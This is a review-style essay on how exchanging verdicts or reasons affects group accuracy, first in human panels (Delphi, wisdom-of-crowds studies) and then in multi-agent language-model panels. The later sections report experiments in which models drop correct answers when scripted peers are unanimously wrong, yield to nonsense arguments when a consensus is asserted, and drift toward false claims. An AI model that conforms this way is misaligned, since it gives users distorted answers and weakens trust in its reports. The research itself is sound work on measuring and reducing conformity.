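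People also respond differently to verdicts they agree with than to verdicts they disagree with. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, asked 120 students to choose between two applicants for a job at a travel agency. After stating a preference, some students were told that two of the other three members agreed with them, some were told that all three disagreed, and some were told nothing. They then read the other members' information sheets, which together showed that the applicant they had not chosen was better. Students who believed they were in the majority gave more weight to new facts that supported their preference than students in the minority did, and were less likely to switch to the better applicant.

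Part of that gap arose because minority students could get the right answer by following the other three people, without weighing any facts. The study was designed so that the better applicant was always the one the student had not chosen, which meant the three people who disagreed with a minority student were right. Biased weighing of new facts accounted for some of the difference between the two groups, but not all of it.

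In the same experiment, Rothmund and colleagues told half of the students that one applicant was demonstrably better and the other half that the choice was a matter of taste. Believing in a right answer made students weigh the facts more evenly, but only if they had heard nothing about the others' preferences.

People who can't see each other's verdicts can still be swayed by their own. In Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, 90 students formed a preference among three applicants for a professorship, then read a transcript of an invented discussion that contained every available fact. They tended to stay with a poor first choice even when the other speakers gave it no support, because facts that fitted the choice seemed better to them than facts that didn't. By comparing individuals with real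 groups, Faulmüller and colleagues estimated that this tendency alone would make almost half of all groups fail on a hidden profile, even if the members shared everything.

This complicates the case for private first answers. Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed less after writing down their own judgment, but a person who has committed to an answer may also be worse at judging the evidence against it. Having members write down their evidence before they choose could avoid this problem, but none of these experiments tried that.

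In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington distinguished verdict-driven juries, which vote early and then argue for their declared positions, from evidence-driven juries, which review the evidence together and vote late. The evidence-driven juries deliberated longer and more thoroughly. However, the juries were not assigned to these styles, so another difference, such as how divided the jurors were at the start, could explain part of the contrast. In mock juries, Davis and his colleagues found that when jurors declare their straw-poll votes one at a time, a run of identical votes can sway the next juror, much as in an information cascade.

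### Seeing only other people's numbers

When verdicts are numbers, a group can average them, and the average can be good even when most of the individual estimates are poor. But people who see only each other's verdicts may copy one another and make the average worse. In Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, estimated quantities such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006 (there were 198). They answered each question five times. Between attempts, they saw the average of the group's latest estimates for some questions, all twelve estimates for others, and nothing for the rest. They were paid for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with one another.

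Estimates converged strongly when people saw one another's numbers and hardly at all when they didn't. The error of the group's combined estimate barely changed, and if anything it fell slightly. The title of the paper therefore needs some explaining, and a piece of algebra that Lorenz and colleagues use helps with this. For estimates xᵢ with average x̄ and true value θ,

(x̄ − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

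The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the true value is 100 and three people converge on the average of their estimates.

| | Estimates | Group average | Individual error | Diversity | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70, 100, 160 | 110 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 100 |
| After | 105, 110, 115 | 110 | 117 | 17 | 100 |

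Diversity has almost disappeared, yet the group's answer is exactly as good as before and the typical member's is much better. The loss of diversity misleads anyone who judges the group by how well its members agree. The true value lies within the range of the first estimates but outside the range of the second, and a reader would probably take the second set's close agreement as a sign of reliability.

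Lorenz and colleagues scored each set of twelve estimates from 0 to 6 by how close the truth was to the middle of the set. Seeing others' numbers lowered the score by about one point and made people more confident, although their group was no more accurate. After a verdict-only exchange, the spread of a panel's revised answers is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust them, and the private first answers are a better guide.

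Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, in which everyone had an equal voice, a centralised network, in which one person had far more influence than the rest, or a control group. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food. Group estimates improved in the decentralised networks and got worse in the centralised ones, according to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*

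When people exchange only numbers, their average can improve if those furthest from the truth move the most. Suppose three people estimate 90, 100 and 170, and the true value is 100. Their average is 120. If everyone moves halfway toward it, the estimates become 105, 110 and 145, and the average is still 120. But if the first two trust their own figures and move only to 93 and 102, while the third still moves to 145, the average falls to about 113. The better-informed people gave their estimates more weight by moving less, even though nobody offered a reason.

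In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) had already reported signs of this from experiments at the RAND Corporation. How much people changed an estimate depended on its distance from the group's median and from the true answer, which they didn't know. The mechanism depends on people having some sense of how good their estimates are, so it can fail when they are confidently wrong. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found such failures. In an anonymous exchange that restricted what participants learned about one another, the group's final accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" a question was, meaning how likely people were to be confidently wrong about it. Most of the learning came from people who had been willing to say they were undecided.

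Centralisation doesn't explain why Lorenz and Becker came to different conclusions, because everyone in a Zurich group saw the same average or the same twelve numbers, so no member was more central than another. The two papers' findings are also closer than their conclusions suggest, since group error fell slightly in Zurich too. The remaining disagreement depends partly on what each team counted as harm and partly on how the first estimates were distributed.

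The Zurich estimates were extremely skewed. For the question about murders, the first estimates averaged 838 because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which reduces the pull of very large values, was 174, much closer to the true figure of 198. When Lorenz and colleagues showed people the ordinary average, it was usually much too high, while people's own estimates were mostly too low. The feedback therefore raised the estimates toward the truth, largely by accident.

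Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tested how much this matters by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those of Lorenz and Becker. They describe the estimate of a group after an exchange as

ω × (the central person's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the average of everyone's estimates),

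where ω runs from 0, when everyone has equal influence, to 1, when a single person decides. When first estimates followed the familiar bell curve, equal influence gave the smaller error. When a few estimates were enormous, unequal influence did better.

A numerical example shows how this can happen. Suppose nine people guess 150, one guesses 6,000, and the truth is 200. The average is 735. If one of the nine is at the centre and ω is 1/3, the group's estimate falls to 540, which is closer. If the person who guessed 6,000 is at the centre, which has a one in ten chance, the estimate rises to 2,490. Centralisation therefore improves the estimate nine times out of ten, and the theoretical model of Almaatouq and colleagues measures how often it does so. But the average size of the error is 535 with or without centralisation. The median of the ten guesses is 150, so taking the median would have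 reduced the error to 50 without any exchange.

Panels that forecast probabilities are less exposed to this, because a probability can't exceed 1 and panels often combine forecasts with a median. Panels that estimate sales, costs or casualties are more like the Zurich students. If such a panel shows its members a summary of their estimates, the choice between mean and median could matter as much as the decision to show numbers.

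### Numbers against reasons in the Delphi method

Forecasters who use the Delphi method have long had to choose between sending experts the group's numbers and sending its reasons. RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s to get the benefits of a committee without its loud voices and social pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a facilitator sends them a summary of the group's answers, and they answer again. After two or three rounds, the facilitator takes the mean or median. In the classical version, the facilitator also asks people whose estimates lie outside the middle half to explain their estimates.

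Dalkey's experiments in 1968 collected about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions from students in Los Angeles. Anonymous feedback tended to make the group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion tended to make them less accurate. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, later counted the studies that compared Delphi groups, which use anonymous feedback, with a simple average of estimates from people who had never interacted. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two.

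Those totals don't show that the feedback was responsible, because people in a Delphi group also get a second chance to think. Some experimenters therefore added a reconsideration control, in which people answered again without feedback. According to Rowe and Wright, these studies suggest that feedback is either unnecessary or harmful. They argue that the kind of feedback was to blame, since most experimenters had sent back only means or medians.

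In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some people no feedback between rounds, gave others means and medians, and gave a third group the other members' reasons without any averages. In the terms used for panels, these conditions are a reconsideration control, a verdict-only exchange and an arguments-only exchange. Accuracy improved most among the people who received reasons. They changed their forecasts less often than people in the other two conditions, but when they did, they tended to move toward the truth. The changes in the other conditions were larger but showed no such tendency.

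Rowe and Wright interpret this to mean, in Deutsch and Gerard's terms, that normative influence moves people more but informational influence moves them in a better direction. Their own control condition casts doubt on the first half of that claim. People who received no feedback had no one to conform to, yet they also changed their forecasts more than those who received reasons. A simpler reading is that people often change their answers without much cause when asked again, and that having arguments to consider makes them less likely to do so. If so, the number of changed answers is a poor measure of what an exchange has achieved, and an experimenter has to count changes for the better and for the worse separately.

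The 1996 experiment had no condition that combined averages with reasons, so it can't show whether adding the averages would have helped or hurt. Best (1974), an older study that Rowe and Wright cite, found some evidence that averages with reasons lead to more accurate judgments than averages alone. Taken together, the two studies suggest that reasons help more than averages alone, whether they replace the averages or accompany them. Rowe and Wright recommend sending experts the mean or median together with everyone's reasons, which is sensible enough, but it is not the exchange that did best in their own experiment.

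Not every study has found that reasons help. In a 2011 experiment by Fergus Bolger and others, adding rationales to the feedback had little effect. *Improving the Delphi process* (Bolger and Wright, 2011), a review, offers some possible explanations for such weak results. People give too much weight to their own opinions and too little to other people's. They may also treat a colleague's confidence as a mark of status, and they follow a consensus even when the minority has a good point. Bolger and Wright still favour sending back detailed reasoning, but they add that the experts need help to examine it closely.

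Panelists' knowledge of the subject also matters. Rowe and Wright describe a study in which computing staff and naval personnel answered factual questions over several rounds. Each panel became more accurate on questions from its own field and less accurate on questions outside it. Someone who knows nothing about a subject has little choice but to move toward the average, and has little ability to judge an argument.

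Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, ran the comparison that the 1996 experiment lacked, in a real Delphi study with experts. One group received only reasons, and the other received reasons and summary statistics. Both groups changed their opinions to about the same degree, but fewer experts dropped out of the reasons-only group. Agreement within that group fell on one set of items, which suggests that reasons without numbers can make experts disagree more. The experts preferred to have both when asked what they wanted in the third round, though they tended to find the reasons somewhat more useful.

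Meijering and Tobi studied drop-out, opinion change, agreement and usefulness, but not accuracy, so a fall in agreement could be good or bad. It would be good if the experts had noticed real differences that a median would have hidden, but not if each had merely found new support for an existing view. The result is a reason not to judge an arguments-only exchange by whether the members converge.

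In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) proposed that researchers focus on "virtuous opinion change", meaning change for the better, whatever method produces it. Their experiment varied the size of the group and the diversity of its opinions instead of the type of feedback. People in small and large groups were more likely to change their forecasts than people in medium-sized groups, but group size had no effect on how much the changes helped.

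### Talking after a private estimate

Delphi's designers kept people apart because open discussion had worked poorly. Dalkey lists three causes: the most talkative person has too much influence but may not know more, much of the talk has little to do with the problem, and people feel pressure to conform. But discussion lets people ask what a colleague meant or object to a particular step in an argument, which a written summary doesn't let them do.

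The nominal group technique is meant to keep that advantage. Members make private estimates, discuss them, and then make new private estimates, which the organiser averages. Rowe and Wright list two studies in which these groups were more accurate than comparable Delphi groups, three that found no notable difference and one in which Delphi did better. These results give little reason to think that live discussion makes estimates much more or less accurate than a written exchange does, provided people record their estimates privately before and after.

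Navajas and his colleagues reported a more striking benefit in 2018. They asked a live audience of several thousand people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer, and finally gave revised answers of their own. The average of the groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the independent first answers, and combining as few as four groups beat averaging the whole crowd. (Researchers have since tried a version of this design with language models.)

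This is more consistent with the results on numbers than it may seem. People influenced one another only within their own group, so errors in one discussion could still cancel against errors in another. An organiser with twenty members could apply this by running four separate discussions instead of one large one. However, the design can't separate the effect of exchanging numbers from that of exchanging arguments, since members were free to do both.

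The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which organisations use to obtain estimates from experts, combines several of these elements. Experts first research the question and record private estimates with their reasons. They then see one another's estimates and reasons without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion meant to clear up ambiguities and bring out evidence, not to reach agreement. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these. In the terms used for panels, IDEA is a full exchange between two private answers, so its results can't show how the same experts would have done if they had seen only one another's reasons.

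### Which exchanges people have compared

The experiments that bear most directly on the choice between exchanges each ran only some of the possible versions.

| Experiment | Nothing from peers | Verdicts only | Reasons only | Both | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rowe and Wright, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Best, 1974 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
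| Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meijering and Tobi | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Exchanging verdicts without reasons has the weakest support. It reliably makes people agree, but its effect on accuracy depends on whose verdicts people see, how those verdicts are summarized, and whether the people who are wrong know they might be. Asking people to answer again without showing them anything from their peers takes little effort and sometimes works as well, so groups should exchange verdicts alone only if doing so works better than that.

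There is a reasonable case for preferring a full exchange, in which people share both verdicts and arguments, to sharing verdicts alone, and organisers of expert panels generally choose it. Sharing arguments alone is rare, but it came out ahead in both of the accuracy experiments that included it. In one, it beat bare averages on forecasts, but the experiment did not include a full exchange. In the other, it beat a full exchange on tasks designed to make people's first verdicts wrong. A fair test would compare all four exchanges on ordinary questions, including some that the first majority gets right, and would include persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

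## What a language model does when it sees its peers' answers

Language models also move toward answers they see from their peers. To measure how far, researchers usually have a model answer a question, read peer messages that the researchers wrote or selected, and answer again. This lets them vary one cue at a time, such as the answer, the number of peers who give it, the peers' names or their stated confidence. The answer has the largest effect, and most of that effect remains when the prompt mentions no peer.

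Models differ so much in how often they conform that no single rate describes them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports conformity rates for 23 open models that faced a unanimous wrong group. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the rates ranged from 2.6 to 59.0 percent. The model at 2.6 percent conformed 17.7 and 53.3 percent of the time on two other datasets. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to a majority ranged from 8 to 90 percent across four models.

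### Bare answers from unanimous peers

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) built the BenchForm benchmark from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions and tested eleven models on it. Each model first answered alone. In separate runs, it answered last, after six other agents had all given the right answer or all given the same wrong one. The table shows how often the model's answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right.

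| Model | Right to wrong, after six wrong peers | Wrong to right, after six correct peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.3% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 56.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 35.9% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 29.0% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The three smallest models followed wrong peers nearly as often as correct ones. Three of the four larger models were two to three times as likely to accept a correction as an error, which suggests that they were checking the peers' answer against the question to some extent.

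BenchForm also gives the peers a track record. In one version, they answer several earlier questions correctly and then get the last one wrong. Among the largest models from five series, this turned 31.3 percent of right answers wrong on average, compared with 23.5 percent when the peers had no history. In the reverse version, the peers get the earlier questions wrong and the last one right. Here 47.2 percent of right answers turned wrong, even though every peer agreed with them. If the models had simply ignored the unreliable peers, they would have kept their right answers. The earlier wrong answers in the prompt may have caused some of these errors, regardless of how reliable the models judged the peers to be.

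In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave 2,500 questions to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept each model's private first answer in the conversation, then showed the model one-line answers from six simulated peers, such as "I go with (B)". When the peers were split, 15.6 percent of right answers turned wrong and 32.7 percent of wrong answers turned right. When the peers were unanimously wrong, 62.9 percent of right answers turned wrong, an increase of 47 percentage points. When they were unanimously correct, 51.5 percent of wrong answers turned right, an increase of only 19 points.

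Qu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. A bare answer may make a model doubt itself without showing it how to solve the problem, and the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. Their baseline also contributes. It was a split condition in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support. Measured against that baseline, correct peers had less room to help and wrong peers had more room to harm.

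A neutral baseline almost eliminates the gap. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) used the same pool of questions with those four models and two smaller ones. Its baseline, a reconsideration control, only asked the model to check its answer. In another condition, the prompt repeated "The answer is B" six times without attributing it to anyone.

| | Asked to check | Wrong answer repeated | Right answer repeated |
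|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that turned wrong | 10.3% | 66.5% | – |
| Wrong answers that turned right | 7.6% | – | 63.1% |

Harmful adoption rose by 56 points and beneficial adoption by 55, so a repeated answer sways small models about equally whether it's right or wrong. The effect persisted when Hu and Qu paraphrased each repetition, so a message that restates its author's conclusion in new words can influence a model about as much as the answer letter alone. When Hu and Qu asserted an option that didn't exist, only 15.2 percent of right answers changed.

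Unanimous peers also make errors more alike. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, 56.8 percent of the answers that were already wrong changed to the wrong option the peers had chosen. Errors that cluster on one option are more likely to win a majority vote than scattered errors.

Asking models to reason step by step before answering cut harmful adoption from 63.9 to 36.5 percent when their peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, but it also made the models less likely to accept corrections. Asking them to reflect at the end lowered both harmful adoption, to 41.2 percent, and beneficial adoption, from 52.7 to 33.4 percent, mostly because models went back to their first answers.

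### When following a majority is reasonable

A model may be right to abandon its answer when six peers disagree. On a question with four options, each model might have a 70 percent chance of choosing the right one and a 10 percent chance of choosing each wrong one. Each independent vote for an option then multiplies its odds by 7. If one model chooses A and six independent peers choose B, the odds favour B by 7⁶ to 7, or 16,807 to 1. If the six peers are near-copies that always make the same errors, they count as one vote, and the odds are even.

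In a scripted experiment, the researchers decide that the peers will be wrong, and the model can't know this. A high rate of harmful adoption therefore shows how much the model would lose with wrong peers, not how often real peers are wrong. The rates from Qu and colleagues give a rough break-even point. When a member disagrees with unanimous peers and one side is right, the member gains on average if the peers are right in more than 62.9 / (62.9 + 51.5), or 55 percent, of such cases, and competent peers should often exceed that rate.

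However, the member's gain may not help the panel. If four of five members choose B and the fifth switches to B, the majority vote is B either way. Because the vote already follows the majority, an exchange can improve the result only by breaking ties or overturning wrong majorities.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, measured how often that happens. Their agents solved puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and some may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time, giving their reasons, and then revised their answers. Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97 percent of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority corrected their answers 34.4 percent of the time at best, and 3.6 percent with the weakest model. These corrections had the strongest association with a good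 final result. Conformity harms a panel that votes mainly by preventing them.

### How disagreements end

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied questions on which agents start out disagreeing and at least one has the correct answer. Their disagreement collapse rate is the share of these questions that do not end with every agent correct. They let two or three agents exchange full responses, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B in various combinations.

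Without a judge, the collapse rate was between 55 and 86 percent in two-member panels and between 27 and 52 percent in three-member panels. These figures look worse than they are because the measure counts continued disagreement as a collapse. Two members who always settled on one of their two answers at random would score 50 percent. Three-member panels have an easier task, since many of their disagreements begin with two members right and one wrong.

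The accuracy results are more mixed. On common-sense questions, two Llama agents scored 83.7 percent, compared with 85.0 percent for one agent alone. On a harder knowledge test, a panel of two Qwen agents and one Llama agent scored 73.0 percent, compared with 66.5 percent for the better single model. Some of that gain may have come from voting alone.

To see whether agreeableness caused the collapses, Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts that assigned models roles ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. Panels without a judge did worst when every member was a peacemaker. They did best with a mix of troublemakers and peacemakers, presumably because someone has to change position for a disagreement to end well.

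### A tally and a single dissenter

Unanimity seems to matter more than the number of peers. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), adding peers who all gave the same answer lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B considerably, while adding peers who disagreed with each other made little difference.

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, separated the effect of the arguments from the effect of announcing a consensus. They selected 400 humanities questions on which Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answer a probability above 80 percent. They showed the model three short arguments for the same wrong answer, written by other models, with no names attached. Some arguments were persuasive and others were deliberately close to nonsense. In half the conditions, the prompt ended with a line saying that all three perspectives agreed on that answer. The table shows how often the model yielded.

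| | Arguments without the closing line | Arguments with the closing line |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly nonsensical arguments | 10.25% | 45.50% |
| Persuasive arguments | 35.75% | 81.00% |

The prompts in the left-hand column come close to an arguments-only exchange because they didn't state each peer's answer separately. The test isn't clean, though, because the peers were instructed to explain why a particular option was right, and such explanations often name the option. Even so, adding one sentence that announced the verdict and the tally more than doubled the damage done by persuasive wrong arguments. Nonsense accompanied by that sentence also had more influence than persuasive arguments without it.

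The closing line combined an answer with a count, and the answer seems to account for much of the effect. With no arguments in the prompt, stating that the correct answer was X produced a yield of 64.0 percent, while stating that three models agreed on X produced 30.25 percent. A larger count did not increase the yield. After three visible arguments, the yield was 82.25 percent with "3 out of 3 sources" and 64.75 percent with "100 out of 100 sources".

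Kumarappan and Mujoo based these percentages on the model's internal activity, not on written answers. They ended each prompt with a phrase that called for an immediate answer letter, then checked whether the activity was closer to the model's usual pattern for the right answer or the wrong one. A model allowed to reason before answering might resist more often.

When three named peers argued for the wrong answer, the model yielded 75.75 percent of the time. This fell to 5.25 percent when one of the three argued for the right answer instead, and to 13.25 percent when that dissenter gave the right answer without an argument. This supports showing verdicts, because the dissenter's answer alone accounted for most of the drop. But the dissenter was always right and the model already knew the answers, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong dissenter would weaken the influence of a correct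 consensus just as easily.

The yield also depends on how a system delivers the peers' messages. A chat model's prompt marks some text as coming from the user and some as the model's own earlier replies. When three of four peers were wrong, the yield was 12.75 percent if their messages appeared in a user's turn and 60.25 percent if the same messages appeared as the model's own replies.

Researchers often attribute this behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings and may reward agreeableness. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this explanation by comparing chat models with their base models, which had only learned to predict text. Across four model families and three kinds of pressure, the base model yielded at least as often as the chat model in 10 of 12 comparisons. With messages placed among its own replies, Qwen's base model yielded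 92.0 percent of the time and its chat model 37.9 percent. Conformity to peers therefore seems to begin in the original training on text, and later training sometimes reduces it. Sycophancy toward a user could have a different origin.

### Names and labels

To explain why it matters whether a prompt labels an answer as the model's own or a peer's, Choi and colleagues treat an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent picks an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After an exchange, it adds an amount w_own to the weight of its own previous answer and w_peer to the weight of its peer's. If a_own and a_peer are the weights before the exchange and T is the total of all the weights afterwards, then when the two disagree,

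conformity = (a_peer + w_peer) / T,

obstinacy = (a_own + w_own) / T.

Conformity here is the chance of adopting the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the chance of keeping one's own. Subtracting one from the other gives

conformity − obstinacy = [(a_peer − a_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / T.

The first bracket reflects what the agent believed already. The second is the identity bias, which depends only on who gave each answer.

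In an invented example, an agent starts with weights of 4 for its own answer, 3 for its peer's and 1 for a third option. If it adds 1 to its own answer and 3 to its peer's, the total is 12, conformity is 6/12 and obstinacy is 5/12. The agent is now more likely to give the peer's answer, although it initially favored its own. If it instead adds 2 to each, conformity is 5/12 and obstinacy is 6/12, so it still favors its own answer.

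Without labels, the agent can't tell which answer was its own, so it has no basis for unequal additions. The gap should therefore average zero among copies of one model. For Llama-8B, the gap fell from 0.261 to 0.009 on a sentence-completion test and from 0.124 to 0.026 on graduate-level science questions. On medical questions, it went past zero, from 0.151 to −0.157.

Anonymity makes agents treat the two answers more evenly, but it doesn't stop them from adopting a peer's answer, which Llama-8B still did in 39 to 47 percent of disagreements without labels. Hu and Qu's results point the same way. Their rate was 66.5 percent with no speaker, 57.4 percent when each line began with a label such as "Person 1", 66.8 percent when named peers spoke in a more conversational style, and 79.4 percent when a panel of expert professors gave the answer. So an impressive title makes an answer more persuasive,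 while an ordinary name adds little or nothing. Repeating one wrong answer could also be more persuasive than adding speakers.

A peer's title is evidence of accuracy only if the system assigns titles on that basis. Qu and colleagues gave roles such as "team leader" to between one and five of a model's six peers and had the others give the opposing answer. When five peers had such roles instead of one, models switched to those peers' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong.

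### Probabilities

When peers share probabilities, a model can move part of the way toward them. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured these movements in eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. He asked for a two-digit percentage but did not rely on the number the model happened to write. Instead he averaged over every number it might have written, weighted by the probability the model gave to each digit:

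x = (1/99) × Σ (10d₁ + d₂) × p(d₁) × p(d₂ given d₁).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the first and second digits, and the sum covers all 100 combinations. A model with a 60 percent chance of writing 70 and a 40 percent chance of writing 80 gets a credence, or degree of belief, of about 0.75.

Each test put a prior statement of belief in the model's mouth, added a peer's probability, and read the model's new credence. Dhayalkar combined seven starting points with seven peer positions, four wordings and 45 claims. A third of the claims were true, a third were popular falsehoods, such as the belief that goldfish have a three-second memory, and a third were unsettled. The peer's influence is

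λ = (new credence − old credence) / (peer's credence − old credence).

A model that starts at 40 percent, sees 80 percent from its peers and moves to 60 has λ = 0.5. If it moves to 90, λ is 1.25, and if it drops to 30, λ is −0.25. Standard theories of how groups reach consensus assume that people average the opinions they hear, which keeps λ between 0 and 1.

Depending on the model, 22 to 68 percent of the updates landed outside the range between the two opinions, and 5 to 24 percent moved away from the peer. Much of this was drift, since models also changed their credence when no peer spoke. When Dhayalkar counted only the updates that left the range against that drift, the share outside the range fell to between 4 and 38 percent.

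A model that leaves the range may still be reasoning well, because averaging is only a convenient assumption. If two forecasters start from even odds and each reach 80 percent on independent evidence, they should reach 94 percent when they pool that evidence. If one is at 80 percent and the other at 60, the first should move up, away from the second, because 60 percent is still mild support for the claim.

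The drift on false claims is harder to justify, because the tests covered high and low starting points equally and sound pooling should not have raised the average. Yet in the smallest model, an exchange raised average credence by 0.248 on false claims and 0.229 on true ones, so its credence rose whether or not the claim was true. In four of the eight models, average credence in false claims clearly fell, by 0.04 to 0.09.

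Small drifts add up over repeated exchanges. Dhayalkar ran groups of 12 agents for eight rounds, after which the average credence in false claims was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B. He suggests screening a model by measuring its drift on known falsehoods in single exchanges. That test would have missed Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, whose average drift on false claims was slightly downward. Running a small group for several rounds is a safer check.

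The wording of messages also affected the agents' final credences. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured updates, Dhayalkar varied only whether messages were neutral, assertive, hedged or verbose. For Qwen2.5-3B, the final average credence across four claims was 0.30 with assertive messages and 0.61 with hedged ones. Assertive wording produced a lower average than neutral wording in seven of the eight models, so more forceful language did not simply increase agreement.

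A possible explanation for movement beyond the range is that each agent has a belief it hasn't fully stated. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, add such a belief to the averaging rule. With a single peer, their update is

new = old + α(peer − old) + β(anchor − old),

where α is the pull of the peer and β the pull of the hidden belief, which they call an anchor. (It comes from inside the model, unlike the wheel-of-fortune number in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.) Take an agent at 0.50 with a peer at 0.60 and an anchor at 0.90. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.34, it moves to 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.136, or about 0.67, which is higher than either stated opinion.

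Pokharel and Dantu had groups of three agents diagnose ten diseases from their symptoms. Over five rounds, each agent saw one neighbour's previous answer and revised its probabilities. A model that includes hidden beliefs has more adjustable terms, so it will fit past data better whether or not the beliefs exist. They therefore fitted the model to some runs and used it to predict the changes in another run.

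| Model | Variation predicted by averaging alone | Variation predicted with hidden beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13% | Worse than guessing the average change |

The evidence for a hidden belief is therefore clear in one of the three models. Every run included a peer, so the runs can't show whether Llama would have reached the same belief by reconsidering alone. The drift in Dhayalkar's control suggests it might have. If so, some of what looks like persuasion in a forecasting panel is a model reaching an opinion it would have reached without its peers.

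### Confidence scores

Members could use confidence scores to decide which peer to believe, if the scores track accuracy. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) added scores from 0 to 100 to debates between two models. The models stated some scores themselves, and others came from the probability a model assigned to the text of its answer. Because models tend to be overconfident, Lin and Hooi also calibrated the scores, using separate questions with known answers to measure how often answers at each confidence level were correct.

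On MMLU, debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B was 78.3 percent accurate without confidence scores and 83.3 percent accurate in the best version with calibrated scores. When the two models disagreed, the system chose an answer at random in the version without scores, but took the more confident model's answer in the version with them. That difference could have raised accuracy even if neither model had read the other's score.

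When the models could see scores, the average accuracy of their own final answers rose from about 78.3 to 82.4 percent. So about four of the five points gained came from better answers after the exchange, and the rest came from the new way of choosing between answers.

In their logic puzzles, Wu and colleagues found no clear benefit from showing self-reported confidence. They ran the same panels of three with confidence hidden and with it visible. Showing it raised the share of characters identified correctly by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (standard error 1.7) and had no significant effect on agreement. The 2.3-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of the size that Lin and Hooi measured, or a small loss.

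The two experiments differ in their tasks, models and panel sizes, so calibration may not be the whole explanation, but it is the difference a designer can most easily change. A raw confidence score reflects both a model's knowledge of the question and its general tendency to sound sure, and a peer cannot separate the two. Calibration removes much of that tendency but requires a set of similar questions with known answers.

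## What peers' reasoning adds and when it misleads

In the most detailed comparison so far, adding reasoning to peers' answers made models more willing to accept corrections and errors alike, and by about the same amount. The reasoning did not seem to help them tell good corrections from bad ones, even though an argument, unlike a bare answer, may contain a step that a model can test. Arguments seem to do more good when the model reading them can redo the steps.

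### One question, three second attempts

That comparison comes from Hao and colleagues. Their five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and disagreed on about a fifth of them. For each copy on 1,040 of these disputed questions, Hao and colleagues ran three separate second attempts, all from the same first answer:

- In the reconsideration control, the copy saw only its own earlier answer.
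- In the verdict-only exchange, it also saw the other four copies' answers.
- In the full exchange, it saw those answers followed by the reasoning behind them.

This produced 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each question. In the control, the copy changed its answer in 37 percent of cases and kept it in the other 3,277. In 960 of those 3,277 cases (29.3 percent), it adopted a peer's answer in the verdict-only exchange. Of these changes, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

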